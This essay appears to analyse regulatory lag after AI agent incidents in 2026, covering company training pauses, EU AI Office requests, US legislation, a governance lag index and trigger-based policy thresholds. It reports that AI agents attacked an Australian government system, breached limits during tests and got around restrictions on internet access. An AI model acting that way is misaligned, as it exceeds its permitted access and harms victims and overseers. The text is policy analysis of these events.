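| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| Early September | A US senator opens an inquiry, and the press reports the first formal EU requests to AI developers | About 60 |
| 29 September | Company heads sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 80 |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents | 118 |
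| 24 November | The Commission receives the companies' replies | 136 |
| December or January | Formal EU proceedings, if they go ahead as planned | 143 to 204 |

The visibility lag was nine days at most, mainly because the victim noticed and said so in public. It was longer where the authorities depended on the developer. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three breaches during tests that dated back to April. The Australian government seems to have learned of its case only from the report. The 84 days include the time it took to recognise what the agent had done and the time it then took to tell the government. A reporting deadline shortens only the second. California's 15-day period, for instance, starts when the developer discovers the incident.

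Officials in Brussels had the same difficulty. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies report incidents but her staff lack an overall view. She said the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission therefore asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

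The AI Act let the EU respond sooner than it otherwise would have, but the timing was unrelated to the incidents. Two years earlier, legislators had set the date when the AI Office's powers would begin, and it happened to fall 22 days after the attack began. Before that date the Commission could only hold talks (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported at the same time that the EU was enlarging the AI Office. The first known formal requests went to selected developers and covered security, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report, without confirming it, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found the documents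 insufficient.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. According to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said that officials were assessing the replies, which had arrived on 24 November. A fine could reach 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption covers them, the EU will be unable to use the Act in this case, even though it had the law in time.

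By early December, 137 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause, no regulator had publicly imposed a binding restriction or a penalty over the attack. Under Liu's looser standard, the lag would end when the Commission opens proceedings.

### Company pauses and the White House accord

The companies acted before any regulator did. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI identified its agents, though the pause itself may have begun sooner. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In another incident on 20 September, an agent got around limits on its internet access. Within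 five days, OpenAI announced a much wider pause, covering most work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved a model release planned for October, according to press reports.

Five days is faster than any government managed. A company can stop its own training with an instruction, as Australian ministers stopped Robodebt. But each company chose what to pause, judged when it was safe to resume, and could change its mind without asking anyone. The pauses covered the development and testing of new models, so customers who had already handed work to earlier models kept using them.

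The White House accord came 80 days after the attack began. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement, mostly for internal and external auditors to assess safety, that left room for later regulation. President Trump had encouraged the industry to police itself. Because nobody can enforce the accord, it does not end the response lag. It could shorten the next one if the auditors publish their findings, since regulators would then depend less on victims and newspapers for information.

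An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, had opened an inquiry. Press reports say it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so its length can't be measured from the disclosure.

### Congress

The United States still had no general federal law on AI in early December 2026. On 4 June, two House members, one from each party, released the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The freeze would have suspended laws in several states that had acted faster than Congress. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

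Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 15 September, a Republican and a Democratic senator pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The November 2026 elections changed which lawmakers will decide on AI legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The main House bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican partner. Her version would override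 only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

Fifty-six senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and overriding a veto takes 67. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for several measures but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Other proposals go further than disclosure. AP mentions bills that would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

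If the new Congress introduced a law in January 2027 and moved at California's pace, the first duty would take effect in January 2028. At New York's pace, developers would have to start registering in September 2028, and the main duties would follow in November. Neither state had to deal with a hostile president, so Congress could take longer.

Congress can also move faster than this record suggests. The incidents became public in the last months of a session, with an election approaching. A new Congress with a mandate might treat them differently. In a September poll by the AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The group Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good legislation. Such a pause would lengthen the response window without making Congress act faster.

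### An average lag for AI

So far the evidence comes from a handful of laws and incidents. Adrian Wedd, who runs a project on AI failures called Failure-First, has tried to measure the lag across many cases with his Governance Lag Index. He publishes the index himself, and it also informs the project's commercial services. Failure-First lists 90 hazards and incidents documented between 2013 and early 2026, from biased police software to injuries caused by robots. For each, it looks for four dates: the first public documentation, the first non-binding guidance, the first binding law and the point at which some authority could enforce that law.

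Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, defines the index as

(guidance − documentation) + (law − guidance) + (enforcement − law)

This is the time from documentation to enforcement, because the two middle dates cancel. Only nine of the 90 cases had reached enforcement. Their median time was 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years, and the range was 65 to 3,008 days.

That median is seriously biased toward quick responses because it leaves out the other 81 cases, which are unfinished. A hazard documented in 2024 can count as finished only if governments dealt with it within about two years. Suppose people document ten hazards a year for twelve years, and governments take two years to regulate half of them and ten years to regulate the rest. The true average is six years, but at the end of the twelve years, 50 quick cases and ten slow ones would have finished, and their average would be 3.3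 years.

This bias suggests that 5.6 years is too short, but the figure could also be too long. For example, researchers documented prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, in September 2022. Wedd counts the case as unfinished in March 2026. If the AI Office's new powers over model security cover it, the case finished in August 2026 after about 3.9 years, and the median of the finished cases falls. Any hazard documented since January 2021 and covered by those powers would also have a lag shorter than the current median. Many of the 81 cases may never finish, because nobody regulates every weakness that a laboratory demonstrates, and those cases have no lag to measure. The true median could therefore be well above or below 5.6 years, or not exist.

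The nine finished cases also differ from one another. Four concern self-driving vehicles, which already had a regulator in the United States. The shortest lag, 65 days, is for a recall after a driverless Waymo car had a near miss with a school bus. The longest is for COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, which journalists showed to be biased in 2016. Failure-First says that binding enforcement became possible in 2024. The AI Act entered into force that year, but it doesn't govern American courts, and its high-risk rules for law enforcement now start in December 2027. Measured to that date, the lag would be more than eleven years.

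Failure-First also compares AI with older industries and concludes that governments respond far more slowly to AI. The comparison is unfair because it measures the two from different starting points. Wedd's paper measures the aviation response from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 until governments grounded the aircraft about four and a half months later. It measures the AI response from when researchers first publish a weakness, possibly years before it harms anyone. The Waymo recall was quicker than the grounding when both are measured from an accident. The aviation figure on the project's website, 12 to 36 months, is the time a regulator takes to approve a new aircraft type before it flies, which isn't a response to harm.

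The index's average is less useful than the contrast it records between systems that already had a regulator and systems that did not. Waymo's regulator already had authority over cars and an identifiable incident to respond to. Financial regulators were in the same position after the Flash Crash and acted in five weeks. Most of the robots and AI agents in the list of 90 had no such regulator.

### Deciding in advance when to act

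Liu's paper on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, proposes timing the observational, institutional and distributive lags separately and tracking the share of deployments that companies report. The observational lag is the time before the authorities can see what has happened, and for the Australian portal it was 84 days. Virkkunen could not have worked out what share of agent incidents companies had reported to her staff, because she didn't know how many incidents there had been.

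Liu would then tie action to the measurements. In a warehouse, for example, a review would start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one platform controlled over half of the automated capacity in a regional market. The response could include advance notice to workers, retraining that employers help to pay for, or a competition inquiry. Liu stresses that these thresholds are unvalidated illustrations and that the aim is to prepare for automation without blocking it. Until companies report better data, governments could use rough substitutes such as announced investments and redundancy notices.

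The idea resembles a law that takes effect only when specified evidence appears, and it would remove much of the argument about whether the evidence is good enough. However, the example thresholds could miss large changes that build up gradually. If a warehouse's robot hours grew by 19% a year, they would more than double in five years without ever setting off the first trigger. If workers' hours fell by 10% a year over the same period, they would end up 41% lower. A trigger based on the level reached, as well as on the yearly change, would catch this. Companies could also manipulate the figures, so Liu wants outside verification.

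Liu's triggers depend on compulsory reporting, and hardly any government yet requires companies to report how they use AI in ordinary work. The incident-reporting duties in California, in New York and in the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers, so a warehouse that delegates its scheduling to software has nothing to report under them.

### Whether the new rules limit delegation

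Most of the new rules leave companies free to delegate as much as they like, so a bank could replace every loan officer with a model and still comply with them. The American state laws require documents and incident reports. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the rules that the EU began to apply in August 2026. These require chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to be labelled. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

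A few of the EU's bans do limit delegation. Since February 2025, for example, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, although the police may use it to support a human assessment. A rule that limits delegation needs this distinction between AI that assists with a decision and AI that makes it.

Older law goes further. France restricted decisions based solely on automated processing in 1978. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Earlier that year a Dutch appeals court found that Uber had dismissed some drivers by automated decision, with little more than symbolic human involvement. China has given people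 a similar right to refuse automated decisions since 2021. Jasanoff's objection to the idea that law lags applies here, since legislators restricted automated decisions long before AI agents existed.

These rights have limits. Under EU law a company may still decide automatically if a contract requires it or the customer explicitly consents, as long as the customer can ask for a person to review the result. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. The right also belongs to the individual who receives the decision, and somebody has to invoke it. A borrower can use it to have a person review a refused loan, but not to make the bank keep enough loan officers to take lending back from the automated system.

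The EU's high-risk rules come closest to that. From December 2027, they will require banks that use AI to assess credit to assign trained, competent people to oversee the system, with the authority to overrule it, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Banks will therefore need some staff who understand lending, and regulators will have records to inspect. However, a bank could comply with a few reviewers, and it would need many more people to make the decisions itself.
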